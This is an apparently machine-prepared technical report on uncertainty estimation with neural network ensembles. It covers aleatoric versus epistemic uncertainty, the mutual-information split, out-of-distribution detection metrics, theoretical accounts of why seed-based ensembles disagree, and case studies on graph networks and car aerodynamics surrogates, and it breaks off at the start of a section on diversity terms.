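# Diversity terms and uncertainty estimation in neural networks

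## What disagreement between neural networks measures

A neural network classifier turns an input, such as a photograph, into a list of probabilities, one for each class in a fixed list. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to lower a loss, which grows with the network's errors on labelled examples. The probabilities look like measures of confidence, but the network can give a high probability to a wrong class. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) shows two test images that a well-known classifier mislabelled, one as "typewriter keyboard" at 83% and the other as "stone wall" at 88%. This problem is worse for inputs unlike the training data. A standard classifier has no output for "none of these", so when it is given an object of an unknown class, its probabilities for the listed classes still add up to 100%.

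One remedy is to train several networks, called members, for the same task and average their predictions. Together, the members form an ensemble. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed the simplest version as a way of estimating uncertainty. Its members train independently and differ only in their random starting weights and the order in which they receive the data. The literature calls this a deep ensemble, but this report uses the term "plain ensemble". Disagreement, or predictive diversity, is how far apart the members' predictions are for one input. Some designers add a diversity term to the training loss to reward the members for disagreeing.

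### Why networks that fit the same data differ

A training loss depends only on a network's outputs at the training inputs, so it can leave the outputs at other inputs undetermined. For example, suppose a model with two weights outputs $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and in every training example $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal and the target is their common value. Every pair of weights with $w_1+w_2=1$ fits the data perfectly. But at the input (2, 0), which is unlike anything in the data, the output is $2w_1$, which can be any number.

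The model's output at (2, 0) depends on its initial weights. Gradient descent, the usual training method, lowers the loss by changing the weights in small steps. Since the two inputs are equal in every training example, each step changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference $d=w_1-w_2$ keeps its random initial value. The trained model outputs $1+d$ at (2, 0). Two members with $d=0.4$ and $d=-0.6$ therefore agree on the whole training set but output 1.4 and 0.4 at (2, 0).

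The training data leave the answer at (2, 0) open, so even with the same data, how much the members disagree there depends partly on the designer's choice of architecture and loss. A model that forces the two weights to be equal outputs 1 at (2, 0) whatever the random start. A slight penalty on large weights, a common addition to the loss, pulls $w_1$ and $w_2$ together and nearly eliminates the disagreement. A diversity term that compares the members at inputs like (2, 0) would drive them apart there without raising the error on the training data.

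In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave the name "underspecified" to a training procedure that could return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They trained production-grade systems repeatedly, changing only choices that did not affect held-out performance, such as the random seed, and then stress-tested them on inputs chosen to probe behaviour that ordinary testing misses. In computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and the analysis of health records, systems that looked equivalent on held-out data behaved differently under the stress tests.

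Models that fit the same data can disagree more when they come from a more flexible class. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with the version space, the set of all hypotheses in a class that fit the data without error. If the hypotheses are rectangles with sides parallel to the axes, all the rectangles that fit their example data agree on two of three query points. If the class also includes tilted rectangles, those that fit the data disagree on all three points.

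Disagreement between networks cannot expose errors that they all share. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. When such a mark predicts the label in the training data, the best-fitting predictor uses it, and every member of an ensemble probably does too. The members would then make the same errors on lesions without ink.

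### Two kinds of uncertainty

A 50% prediction can have two different causes. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but they can look up the word in a dictionary, whereas nothing settles the toss before the coin lands. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the outcome itself and remains even if the right model is known. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which model is right, and suitable further data would usually reduce it.

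In climate forecasting, for example, both physical and statistical models predict the El Niño cycle, the irregular warming and cooling of the tropical Pacific, less accurately through the northern spring. McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, point out that a skilled model should then assign spread-out probabilities with confidence, and that low accuracy in spring is not evidence that a better-informed model exists.

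The word "suitable" matters in the definition of epistemic uncertainty because some data would not reduce it. In the two-weight model above, a million further examples with $x_1=x_2$ would leave $d$ unchanged, but a single noise-free example with unequal inputs would determine it. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) formally distinguishes epistemic uncertainty that more data of the same sort removes from the remainder, which requires a richer source of data. The remainder is more interesting for anyone who relies on an ensemble to flag unfamiliar inputs, since a larger sample from the same distribution may never contain such inputs.

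The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is a modelling convention that depends on the model class and the features, as Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) argue in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*. For example, two classes may overlap when the data record one feature but separate cleanly when the data also record a second. What looked like noise was then due to a missing measurement, but a model that uses both features has more to learn and needs more data. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and argues that the two words have come to cover several distinct quantities.

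The distinction is still useful in practice when a system can decline to answer, hand the case to a person or ask for more labels, because labeling a purely noisy input wastes money. If the system must answer every query, the source of its uncertainty may make no difference to the answer.

### Splitting the uncertainty of an ensemble

Entropy, $H(p)=-\sum_c p(c)\ln p(c)$, is the usual measure of how spread out a prediction $p$ is over the classes $c$. It is 0 if one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\ln C$, if $C$ classes share it equally. For an ensemble of $M$ networks, let $p_m$ be the prediction of network $m$ and $\bar p$ the average of these predictions. The total uncertainty of the ensemble is $H(\bar p)$.

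To find the part of it that comes from disagreement, measure how far each member lies from the average with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p_m\|\bar p)=\sum_c p_m(c)\ln\frac{p_m(c)}{\bar p(c)}$, which is 0 only if the two predictions coincide. Then take the mean over members and split the logarithm:

$$\frac1M\sum_m \mathrm{KL}(p_m\|\bar p)=\frac1M\sum_m\sum_c p_m(c)\ln p_m(c)\;-\;\sum_c\Big[\frac1M\sum_m p_m(c)\Big]\ln\bar p(c).$$

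The first term on the right is minus the average entropy of the members. The square bracket in the second is $\bar p(c)$ itself, so that term, with its minus sign, is $H(\bar p)$. Rearranged:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{average member entropy}}+\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m \mathrm{KL}(p_m\|\bar p)}_{\text{mutual information}}.$$

The last term is called the mutual information score because it measures the information shared between a randomly chosen member and an outcome drawn from that member's prediction. It equals the average amount by which knowing the member reduces uncertainty about the outcome. In the literature, the average member entropy is the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, and the mutual information is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

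Three ensembles of two members, each choosing between two classes, show what the split adds (natural logarithms throughout):

| First member | Second member | Average | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.01, 0.99) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 |

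The average prediction and its entropy are the same in every row. In the first row, both members give each class a probability of one half. In the second, each member is nearly certain but they favour opposite classes, so almost all of the total entropy comes from disagreement. In the third, the members also favour opposite classes, but only weakly, and the mutual information is barely above zero. Gillis and Trappenberg list such low scores for diffuse but distinct predictions among the standing criticisms of mutual information.

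A further objection is that mutual information is not highest under complete ignorance. Suppose that a coin's bias is unknown and every bias from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. The total entropy is 0.693, the average entropy over the possible coins is 0.5, and the mutual information is 0.193. If we instead know that the coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability, we know much more about it, yet the mutual information rises to 0.693. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites objections of this type and instead uses the variance of the members' probabilities for each class. But variance has the same problem, since it is 1/12 for the wholly unknown coin and 1/4 for the trick coin. Hüllermeier and Waegeman had already noted that variance is not highest under a uniform distribution. Both measures are highest when members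 confidently contradict each other, so a low score based on either does not rule out ignorance.

For regression, where the target is a number, each member can output a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$, its estimate of the noise. With $\bar\mu$ for the average of the means, the variance of the combined prediction is

$$\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m\sigma_m^2}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

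Under member $m$, the expected square of the target is $\sigma_m^2+\mu_m^2$. Averaging this over the members and subtracting $\bar\mu^2$ gives the two terms. Two members that both predict 22 with variance 5 have a total variance of 5, all of it noise. Two that predict 20 and 24, each with variance 1, also have a total of 5, of which 4 is disagreement. The formula is an instance of the law of total variance and holds for predictions of any shape with finite variance, but it depends only on their means and variances. If one member predicts a single peak around 0 and another predicts two peaks at equal distances on either side, with the same overall variance, the epistemic term is zero even though the forecasts differ. For this reason, *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) uses mutual information, which depends on the full shape of each prediction.

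Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, derived both splits for Bayesian neural networks, which keep a probability distribution over their weights instead of a handful of trained copies, as an ensemble does. In a toy problem where the noise varied with the input and the data were plentiful in some regions and sparse in others, the epistemic term was high where data were scarce, but the total uncertainty did not identify those regions. They then used each quantity to choose which points to label next. After 150 rounds, choosing by the epistemic term gave the better test log-likelihood (higher is better) on this problem, −1.79 against −1.92, and on a simulated control task, 1.18 against 0.57. On a third problem, where total and epistemic uncertainty rose and fell together, choosing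 by the epistemic term gained almost nothing. These problems are small and the method is not a plain ensemble, so the results don't show whether a plain ensemble's disagreement tracks epistemic uncertainty as well. That depends on where the disagreement comes from.

### Kinds of unfamiliar input

An input is familiar, or "in-distribution", if it comes from the training distribution. Otherwise it is unfamiliar, or "out-of-distribution" (OOD). There are three kinds of unfamiliar input, and they call for different responses. We can illustrate them with a car's vision system trained on daytime pictures of cars, lorries and pedestrians.

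- **Known classes under changed conditions.** At night a car is still a car. The right label exists and the system should try to give it, though its accuracy may drop. This is covariate shift.
- **New classes close to the known ones.** A bicycle has no correct label on the list but appears in the same streets, through the same camera. This is near-OOD.
- **New classes far from the known ones.** A microscope image of tissue differs in content and in almost every visual property. This is far-OOD.

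The night-time road and the bicycle are examples from *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024), which treats a change of classes and a change of conditions as separate axes. Far-OOD inputs usually differ from familiar ones on both axes, which makes them easier to tell apart. *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) used images from 200 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as the familiar inputs. Its unfamiliar sets ranged from other ImageNet classes of similar meaning to frames from colonoscopy videos and random noise.

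Researchers broadly agree that a system should withhold its prediction on new classes, but not on what it should do under changed conditions. *COOkeD* (2025) counts inputs from changed conditions as familiar because the classifier ought to handle them, so an alarm on the night-time car would be a mistake. McAfee and Barnes do want an alarm when a warming climate shifts the ocean variables used in training, and they use disagreement as the warning. The same score can therefore fail one benchmark and pass another. This conflict matters in practice because detectors meant to find new classes often react to changed conditions instead, as *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports.

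### The metrics, and why one is not enough

Accuracy is the share of inputs for which the most probable class is the right one, regardless of how probable that class was. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is $-\ln p(y)$ averaged over the test set, where $p(y)$ is the probability that the prediction gave to the true class. Lower is better. A probability of 0.99 for the true class gives a loss of 0.010, 0.5 gives 0.693, and 0.01 gives 4.605, so a few confident errors can dominate the average. The Brier score penalises the same faults less severely. It is the sum over classes of the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Some papers divide it by the number of classes. NLL and the Brier score are both proper scoring rules, which means that the true probabilities, and only those, give the best expected score.

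Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example that 80 out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. The common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins.

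A detector computes an uncertainty score for each input, such as total entropy or mutual information, and flags the input as unfamiliar if the score exceeds a threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a random familiar one. It is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation. FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones, so lower values are better.

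A high AUROC can accompany a high FPR@95. Suppose that every unfamiliar input scores 0.5, while 90 of 100 familiar inputs score 0.1 and the other 10, which are genuinely ambiguous, score between 0.8 and 1. The AUROC is 90%. But accepting 95 familiar inputs requires a threshold above 0.8, which also accepts every unfamiliar input, so the FPR@95 is 100%. Xia and Bouganis found a milder gap in real results. Across nine unfamiliar sets, they measured an average AUROC of 86.0% and an FPR@95 of 62.1% for the entropy of a single network.

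Accuracy, calibration and detection are separate goals, and improving one can leave another unchanged or make it worse. Guo and colleagues tracked a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small pictures in 100 classes. Late in training, its test error fell from 29% to 27%, but its predicted probabilities got worse, as measured by test NLL. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a single constant before they become probabilities, improves calibration without changing accuracy. A classifier that outputs (0.5, 0.5) for every input from two equally common classes is perfectly calibrated but can't tell the classes apart.

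Detection is more separate still, because accuracy, NLL and calibration all need a correct label, and an input from a new class has none among the model's classes. AUROC and FPR@95 depend only on the order of the scores, so squaring a set of positive scores would change neither, even if the squares were meaningless as probabilities. Gillis and Trappenberg add that good calibration on familiar data only weakly predicts behaviour once the data shift. The first two ensembles in the table have identical averaged predictions, so their accuracy, NLL, Brier score and calibration error are the same, whatever the true labels are. Distinguishing the two ensembles requires a score computed from the individual members.

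## Training a plain ensemble, and where its disagreement comes from

A plain ensemble needs no new architecture and only small changes to an ordinary training script. The procedure of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues has four steps.

1. Choose a network and a training loss that is a proper scoring rule, so that overstated confidence raises the expected loss. In classification, the standard cross-entropy loss is simply the NLL on the training examples and already meets this condition.
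2. Train $M$ copies of the network on the whole training set. Each copy gets its own random seed, which sets its starting weights and the order of its examples, and no information passes between the copies.
3. For a new input, run all $M$ members. In classification, average their probabilities. In regression, combine their means and variances with the variance formula given earlier.
4. Compute an uncertainty score from the members' predictions, such as total entropy or the mutual information score.

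The original procedure also had an optional step, adversarial training, which adds copies of the training inputs shifted slightly in the direction that raises the loss. Later studies usually leave it out.

Regression needs one change to the network. A network that minimises squared error outputs a single number and no estimate of the noise. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues gave each member two outputs, a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, and used the NLL of a normal distribution as the loss. Without its constant, this is

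$$\ell=\tfrac12\ln\sigma^2+\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

A larger variance reduces the second term, most of all where the errors are large, but increases the first term everywhere. If the error is 2, a variance of 1 gives a loss of 2.00, a variance of 4 gives 1.19 and a variance of 16 gives 1.51. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error, here 4, so training moves the variance output towards the typical squared error for each kind of input. Without this output, the spread of the members' means would be the only measure of uncertainty, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this spread alone understated the errors.

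Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used five members by default. Five members need five times the storage of one network and five times the computation in both training and prediction, although they can run in parallel. The researchers got worse results when they trained each member on a different random sample of the data, as random forests do. A sample of the same size as the dataset, drawn with replacement, contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and neural networks usually benefit from more data.

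When an ensemble averages its members' probabilities, its NLL is never higher than their average NLL, because $-\ln p$ is a convex function. If two members give the true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, their losses are 0.105 and 0.693, which average 0.399. The averaged probability of 0.7 has a loss of 0.357, which is 0.042 lower. The two losses are equal only when the members give the true class the same probability. The ensemble can still have a higher loss than its best member, as it does here (0.357 versus 0.105).

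### The early evidence

*Deep Ensembles: A Loss Landscape Perspective* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) examined why random starting weights work so well, and helped make plain ensembles the standard method. It compared image classifiers by their weights and by the share of test images on which their predicted labels differed. Networks trained from different random starts reached distinct solutions that disagreed on many images. Snapshots of one network late in its training, or networks sampled from around one solution, made similar predictions even when their weights were far apart. At a given accuracy, random starts produced more disagreement than any of the sampling methods.

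*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) tested ensembles and several rival methods under dataset shift, using increasingly distorted images as well as text and advertising data. Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the shift grew. Plain ensembles held up best on most measures, and about five members gave most of the benefit.

Gillis and Trappenberg still rate plain ensembles as the gold standard for uncertainty estimates, and they associate the strongest estimates with methods whose members reach different solutions. But even when an ensemble gives better probabilities than one network, its disagreement may not be a correct estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The members differ only in their seeds, whereas epistemic uncertainty depends on which models remain plausible given the data.

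### The case that seeds capture epistemic uncertainty

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, connect the two through the bootstrap, a statistical method that imitates the collection of a new dataset. It gives the training examples random weights, fits the model again and repeats this many times. Jain and Bates compute the mutual information score from the refitted models. They prove that, as the number of examples $n$ grows, the ratio of this score to the true Bayesian mutual information approaches 1. Both are approximately

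$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_k\frac{\sigma_k^2}{p_k},$$

where $p_k$ is the true probability of class $k$ at the test input and $\sigma_k^2/n$ is the approximate variance of the fitted probability. With two classes, the same variance therefore counts about 25 times as much when the true probability is 0.99 as when it is 0.5. Variation between models is a clearer sign of missing knowledge when the outcome itself is almost certain.

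They then split the bootstrap score into two parts. Let $p_{b,s}$ be the prediction of a network trained on reweighted dataset $b$ with seed $s$, let $\bar p_b$ be the average over seeds for that dataset, and let $\bar p$ be the average over everything. Adding and subtracting the average of $H(\bar p_b)$ gives

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)-\operatorname{mean}_b H(\bar p_b)}_{\text{resampling part}}\;+\;\underbrace{\operatorname{mean}_b\big[H(\bar p_b)-\operatorname{mean}_s H(p_{b,s})\big]}_{\text{seed part}}.$$

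The resampling part comes from changes in the data, and the seed part from randomness in training. A plain ensemble's mutual information has the same form as the seed part, except that it uses the original dataset.

Jain and Bates measured all three quantities on four classification tasks: everyday photographs (CIFAR-10 and ImageNet), skin lesions (ISIC) and news articles (AG News). They used 110 networks for each task except ImageNet, with ten seeds on each of ten reweighted datasets plus the plain ensemble. For ImageNet they used 20. The two ratios below are slopes of lines fitted across test inputs, and the correlation compares how the plain ensemble and the seed part rank those inputs.

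| Measure | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | ISIC | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling part ÷ seed part | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Plain ensemble ÷ seed part | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Rank correlation | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

The seed part was larger on every task, and the plain ensemble reproduced most of it. Jain and Bates conclude that plain ensembles succeed because they capture the main component of a sound estimator.

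The proof supports this conclusion less than it seems to, because it assumes that the model class contains the truth, that enough data would single out one setting of the parameters, and that each fit comes very close to the optimum for its dataset. Under these assumptions, two fits to the same data with different seeds give almost the same model, so the seed part is negligible beside the resampling part. The experiments found the opposite, which suggests that the assumptions fail for these networks. Jain and Bates call correct specification and identifiability "tenuous" for deep networks. They illustrate the close match between the bootstrap and a Bayesian posterior with logistic regression, where the seed makes essentially no difference to the fitted model.

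Short training may also have enlarged the part of the disagreement that comes from the seed on CIFAR-10. The networks trained for 15 passes through the data and reached 83% accuracy, well below what this architecture can achieve. The comparison of the ensemble with the bootstrap used ordinary test inputs on all four tasks, so it doesn't establish that either gives the right answer on unfamiliar ones.

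### The case that disagreement depends on the training procedure

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* contains two theorems showing that disagreement between ensemble members can be a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty. In one, the members converge to the same answer although epistemic uncertainty remains. In the other, an optimisation setting controls how much they differ.

The following example illustrates the convergence theorem. A hidden fair coin decides between two worlds. At input A, labels are random in both worlds. At input B, the label is 1 with probability 0.9 in one world and 0.1 in the other. All the data come from A, so they carry no information about the coin. The ideal prediction at B is therefore 0.5. The true epistemic uncertainty there is the entropy of that prediction minus the entropy that would remain if the world were known, which is $0.693-0.325=0.368$.

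When each member is trained on many simulated problems of this type, with the answer at B included in the loss, the prediction with the lowest expected loss is 0.5, because half of the problems come from each world. Every well-trained member approaches 0.5, so the disagreement disappears. In an experiment with eight small networks, the mutual information score fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, while the true value stayed at 0.368. The score would have matched the true value only if some members had predicted 0.9 and others 0.1, but the loss penalises both predictions.

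The theorem assumes that a unique predictor minimises the expected loss and that training finds it. These assumptions fit networks trained on many simulated datasets to make predictions from a new one. They fit a plain ensemble less well, because its members train once on a single dataset, which usually allows many solutions.

The second theorem deals with that situation for a linear model, $f(x)=x^\top w$. It assumes more weights than training examples, labels without noise, and gradient descent in very small steps on the squared error. The starting weights $w_0$ are independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation $\alpha$. Each update is a combination of the training inputs, so training never changes the part of $w_0$ that is perpendicular to all of them. Let $P$ be the projection onto those perpendicular directions. The trained weights are then

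$$w_\infty=Pw_0+w_{\text{data}},$$

where $w_{\text{data}}$ depends only on the training data. Two members differ only in $Pw_0$, so the variance of their predictions at a new input $x_\star$ is $\alpha^2\|Px_\star\|^2$.

For comparison, suppose that a Bayesian believes before seeing the data that the true weights are independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation $\tau$. The noise-free data fix the weights along the training inputs and leave the belief about the perpendicular directions as it was. The exact epistemic variance is therefore $\tau^2\|Px_\star\|^2$, and the ensemble's estimate is wrong by a factor of

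$$\frac{\alpha^2\|Px_\star\|^2}{\tau^2\|Px_\star\|^2}=\left(\frac{\alpha}{\tau}\right)^2.$$

In the two-weight model from the start of this report, all training inputs lie along the direction (1, 1). At the input (2, 0), the perpendicular part is (1, −1), whose squared length is 2. If $\tau=1$, the correct variance is 2. An ensemble whose members have a starting scale of $\alpha=0.1$ gives a variance of 0.02, and one with $\alpha=10$ gives 200. Every member of both ensembles fits the data perfectly, so the training error can't be used to tell which scale is right. In simulations with 60 weights, 20 examples and 256 members, the measured variance matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%.

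However, the factor is the same for every input, so changing $\alpha$ doesn't change the order of the scores or AUROC. In this model, the ensemble ranks inputs exactly as the Bayesian calculation does, and only the scale of its scores is wrong. The ranking would also be wrong if the prior had more variance in some directions than others while the starting weights had the same variance in all directions. If the starting weights are drawn from the prior, the members are exact samples from the posterior, a result the paper credits to Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018). Designers of deep networks usually choose the starting scale to make training stable, not to express a prior belief.

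### Whether the two accounts conflict

The theorems don't contradict each other, because their assumptions can't hold at the same time. Jain and Bates assume data that eventually single out one model. The linear theorem assumes more weights than examples, so many models fit perfectly. In the example with inputs A and B, the hidden coin can never be inferred from the data.

The two papers do disagree about what seed variation means in a practical network, where neither set of assumptions holds exactly. Jain and Bates interpret a large seed part as the main component of epistemic uncertainty, while *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* treats it as leftover noise from the starting weights. The measurements in the table fit both interpretations. A dominant seed part also doesn't show that the score is the right size. In the linear model, each member already fits every example exactly,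 so giving the examples new positive weights would change nothing. The resampling part would be zero and the seed part would make up the whole score, even if $\alpha$ were a hundred times too large.

A more informative experiment would vary the scale of the initial weights in deep networks and compare the networks' disagreement with a trusted reference. Until someone does this for a given network, disagreement within an ensemble of such networks is better used to rank inputs by uncertainty than to measure how much uncertainty there is. The ranking also needs testing on unfamiliar inputs, because the members' predictions can converge.

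### Graph networks whose members converge

*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) reports convergence in ordinary training. Graph neural networks work on data made up of nodes and connections, such as road networks or molecules. Each layer updates a node by combining it with its neighbours. The researchers trained five-member plain ensembles on eight datasets and repeated the experiments ten times.

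The clearest failure was in predicting traffic speeds on a road network. A trivial predictor that gave every place the same normal distribution had an NLL of 1.37. A single graph network was more accurate, with a typical error of 13.5 against 16.4, but its NLL was 2.51 because it was badly overconfident. The ensemble only reduced the NLL to 2.39. Much better uncertainty estimates were possible on these data. A Bayesian network of the same family reached 1.32, and a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from the training nodes, reached 0.98.

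On the other datasets, the ensembles usually beat the trivial predictor but improved little on a single network. Vieira and colleagues express the gain as $e$ raised to the difference in NLL, the factor by which the ensemble raises the typical probability of the true outcome. The gain was below 1% in classification and typically about 5% in regression, with a maximum near 14%. They compare this with about 20% in well-known computer vision results. Predictions became much worse under a shift that placed the most densely interconnected parts of the graph in the test set. On one dataset, the share of variance that the ensemble explained fell from 0.60 to 0.36. The ensemble's gain still stayed below 3% on that dataset and below 1% on the other dataset tested.

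To find out where the small gains came from, Vieira and colleagues kept the ensemble's averaged mean in regression but replaced its variance with that of one random member. The NLL hardly changed on two of the three datasets, so the gain there came from a more accurate mean and not from better uncertainty. In classification, the average member's NLL nearly equaled the ensemble's, so the members gave the true class almost the same probabilities.

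These members had not converged to the same weights. Averaging their weights into one network generally gave worse performance than a single member, as one would expect if the members were separate solutions. This qualifies the lesson of Fort and colleagues, because different solutions in weight space help an ensemble only if they make different predictions.

Vieira and colleagues trace the convergence partly to the way graph networks smooth their predictions across neighbours. Define the energy $\mathcal E(f)$ of a set of predictions as the sum, over all connected pairs of nodes, of the squared difference between their predictions. Suppose that the members' average energy is at most $\rho$ and that every member fits the training nodes exactly. The argument then takes three steps:

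- A member's prediction is the ensemble mean $\bar f$ plus a deviation $e$. The cross terms cancel on average, so $\mathcal E(\bar f)$ plus the average of $\mathcal E(e)$ is at most $\rho$.
- The mean also fits the training nodes. It therefore has at least the smallest energy that any such fit can have, $\mathcal E_{\min}$, which leaves at most $\rho-\mathcal E_{\min}$ for the deviations.
- The deviation is zero at every training node and can grow only through differences between neighbours. The total variance over all nodes is therefore at most $(\rho-\mathcal E_{\min})/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is small if some nodes have poor connections to the training nodes.

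Strong smoothing keeps $\rho$ low and leaves little room for disagreement. The dataset with the largest gain is one where neighbouring nodes often differ, which fits this account. But the bound is an upper limit, and it can't explain why the Bayesian network did better on the road data than an ensemble of the same family. The study measured probabilities under shift, not the detection of unfamiliar inputs, so it doesn't show how well the remaining disagreement would rank such inputs.

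### Car shapes outside the training data

Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) did test detection, in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*. A surrogate is a network that replaces a slow engineering simulation, and theirs predicts the air pressure and friction on the surface of a car. They trained an ensemble of five members on fastback cars, whose roofs slope down to the tail, and tested it on 100 new fastbacks, 100 notchbacks, which have a separate boot, and 100 estate cars. They scored each car by the average standard deviation across members.

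| Measure, relative to fastbacks | Notchbacks | Estate cars |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC (95% interval) | 0.562 (0.480 to 0.641) | 0.883 (0.832 to 0.928) |
| Growth in pressure error | 1.037 | 1.346 |
| Growth in pressure disagreement | 1.007 | 1.108 |

The ensemble separated estate cars from fastbacks fairly well but was close to chance on notchbacks. This matters little to an engineer who wants to catch bad predictions, because the pressure error on notchbacks rose by less than 4%, but an engineer who needs a warning for every new body style would get almost none for notchbacks. On estate cars, the error rose by 35% and the disagreement by only 11%, so the size of the disagreement understated how much worse the predictions had become.

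The ensemble's standard deviations were too small even for familiar cars. Intervals that should have contained 95% of the true values contained only 68% on fastbacks. Tangsali and colleagues corrected this by multiplying the standard deviations by constants between 2.6 and 3.4, which they fitted on separate fastbacks. Coverage rose to 95.4% on fastbacks and 94.7% on both unfamiliar body styles. As in the linear example, the ranking was useful but the scale needed correction, though this could have other causes here. The members may share errors, which disagreement cannot reveal, and the ensemble had no variance output to account for them. The study also trained only one ensemble, so its intervals for AUROC reflect variation in the choice of test cars but not in the choice of the five seeds.

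When a quantity combines many outputs, as aerodynamic drag does, its estimated uncertainty depends on whether the errors in those outputs are treated as independent. Tangsali and colleagues first combined the uncertainties at separate points of the surface as if they were independent. When they instead computed the drag from each member's complete prediction, the standard deviation of the results was 15 to 22 times as large. Errors at neighbouring points tend to go in the same direction, and only the complete predictions preserve this correlation.

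### Checks before adding a diversity term

A diversity term adds another setting to tune, so it's worth finding out first what the plain ensemble lacks, starting with whether each member is fully trained. Incomplete training makes networks disagree, and that disagreement disappears with further training. Plotting disagreement on familiar and unfamiliar inputs over the course of training shows whether the gap between the two curves persists.

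The next step is to compare the ensemble with its members on familiar test data. If the average member's NLL is almost equal to the ensemble's, the members are nearly interchangeable. In regression, replacing the ensemble's variance with that of one random member, as Vieira and colleagues did, separates the effect of better means from that of better uncertainty. The best single member, chosen on validation data, also belongs in the comparison, because it sometimes performs nearly as well as the whole ensemble with a fifth of the computation at inference.

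The most important test uses unfamiliar inputs like those expected in practice, at several distances from the training data. Results for near and far inputs should stay separate, since an average over notchbacks and estate cars would have hidden the failure on notchbacks. Where correct answers exist, the test should also check whether the disagreement grows with the error. If only the error grows, the disagreement fails to flag the inputs where the ensemble is least accurate.

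It also helps to retrain the ensemble with a different scale for the initial weights and a different penalty on large weights. If the scores change in size but rank the inputs in the same order, a correction fitted on held-out familiar data may be enough. A change in the order is more serious, because whether an input is flagged then depends on a setting nobody chose for that purpose.

Some apparent failures come from having too few members. Tangsali and colleagues estimate that, under idealised assumptions, a standard deviation computed from $M$ members has a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{2(M-1)}$, which is 35% for five members and 16% for twenty. If the score for the same input changes greatly when five members are retrained with different seeds, adding a few members is a simpler fix than changing the loss.

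True epistemic uncertainty can rise as the training set grows, so the common check that an uncertainty estimate shrinks with more data can mislead. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* includes a case in which the true epistemic uncertainty at an unfamiliar input rises from 0.0115 to 0.0145 as the number of familiar examples grows from 2 to 32.

A diversity term is most justified when well-trained ensemble members agree on unfamiliar inputs despite making large errors, and when adding members or changing the initialization scale doesn't reduce that agreement.

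## Adding a diversity term computed on the training data

A diversity term makes each member's training depend on the other members' predictions. The usual kind compares the members' predictions on the labelled training examples, so it needs no extra data. The idea comes from regression, where an exact equation relates disagreement to error.

### The ambiguity decomposition

For one input, let $f_m$ be the prediction of member $m$, $\bar f$ the average prediction and $y$ the target. Each member's error splits into its distance from the average and the error of the average:

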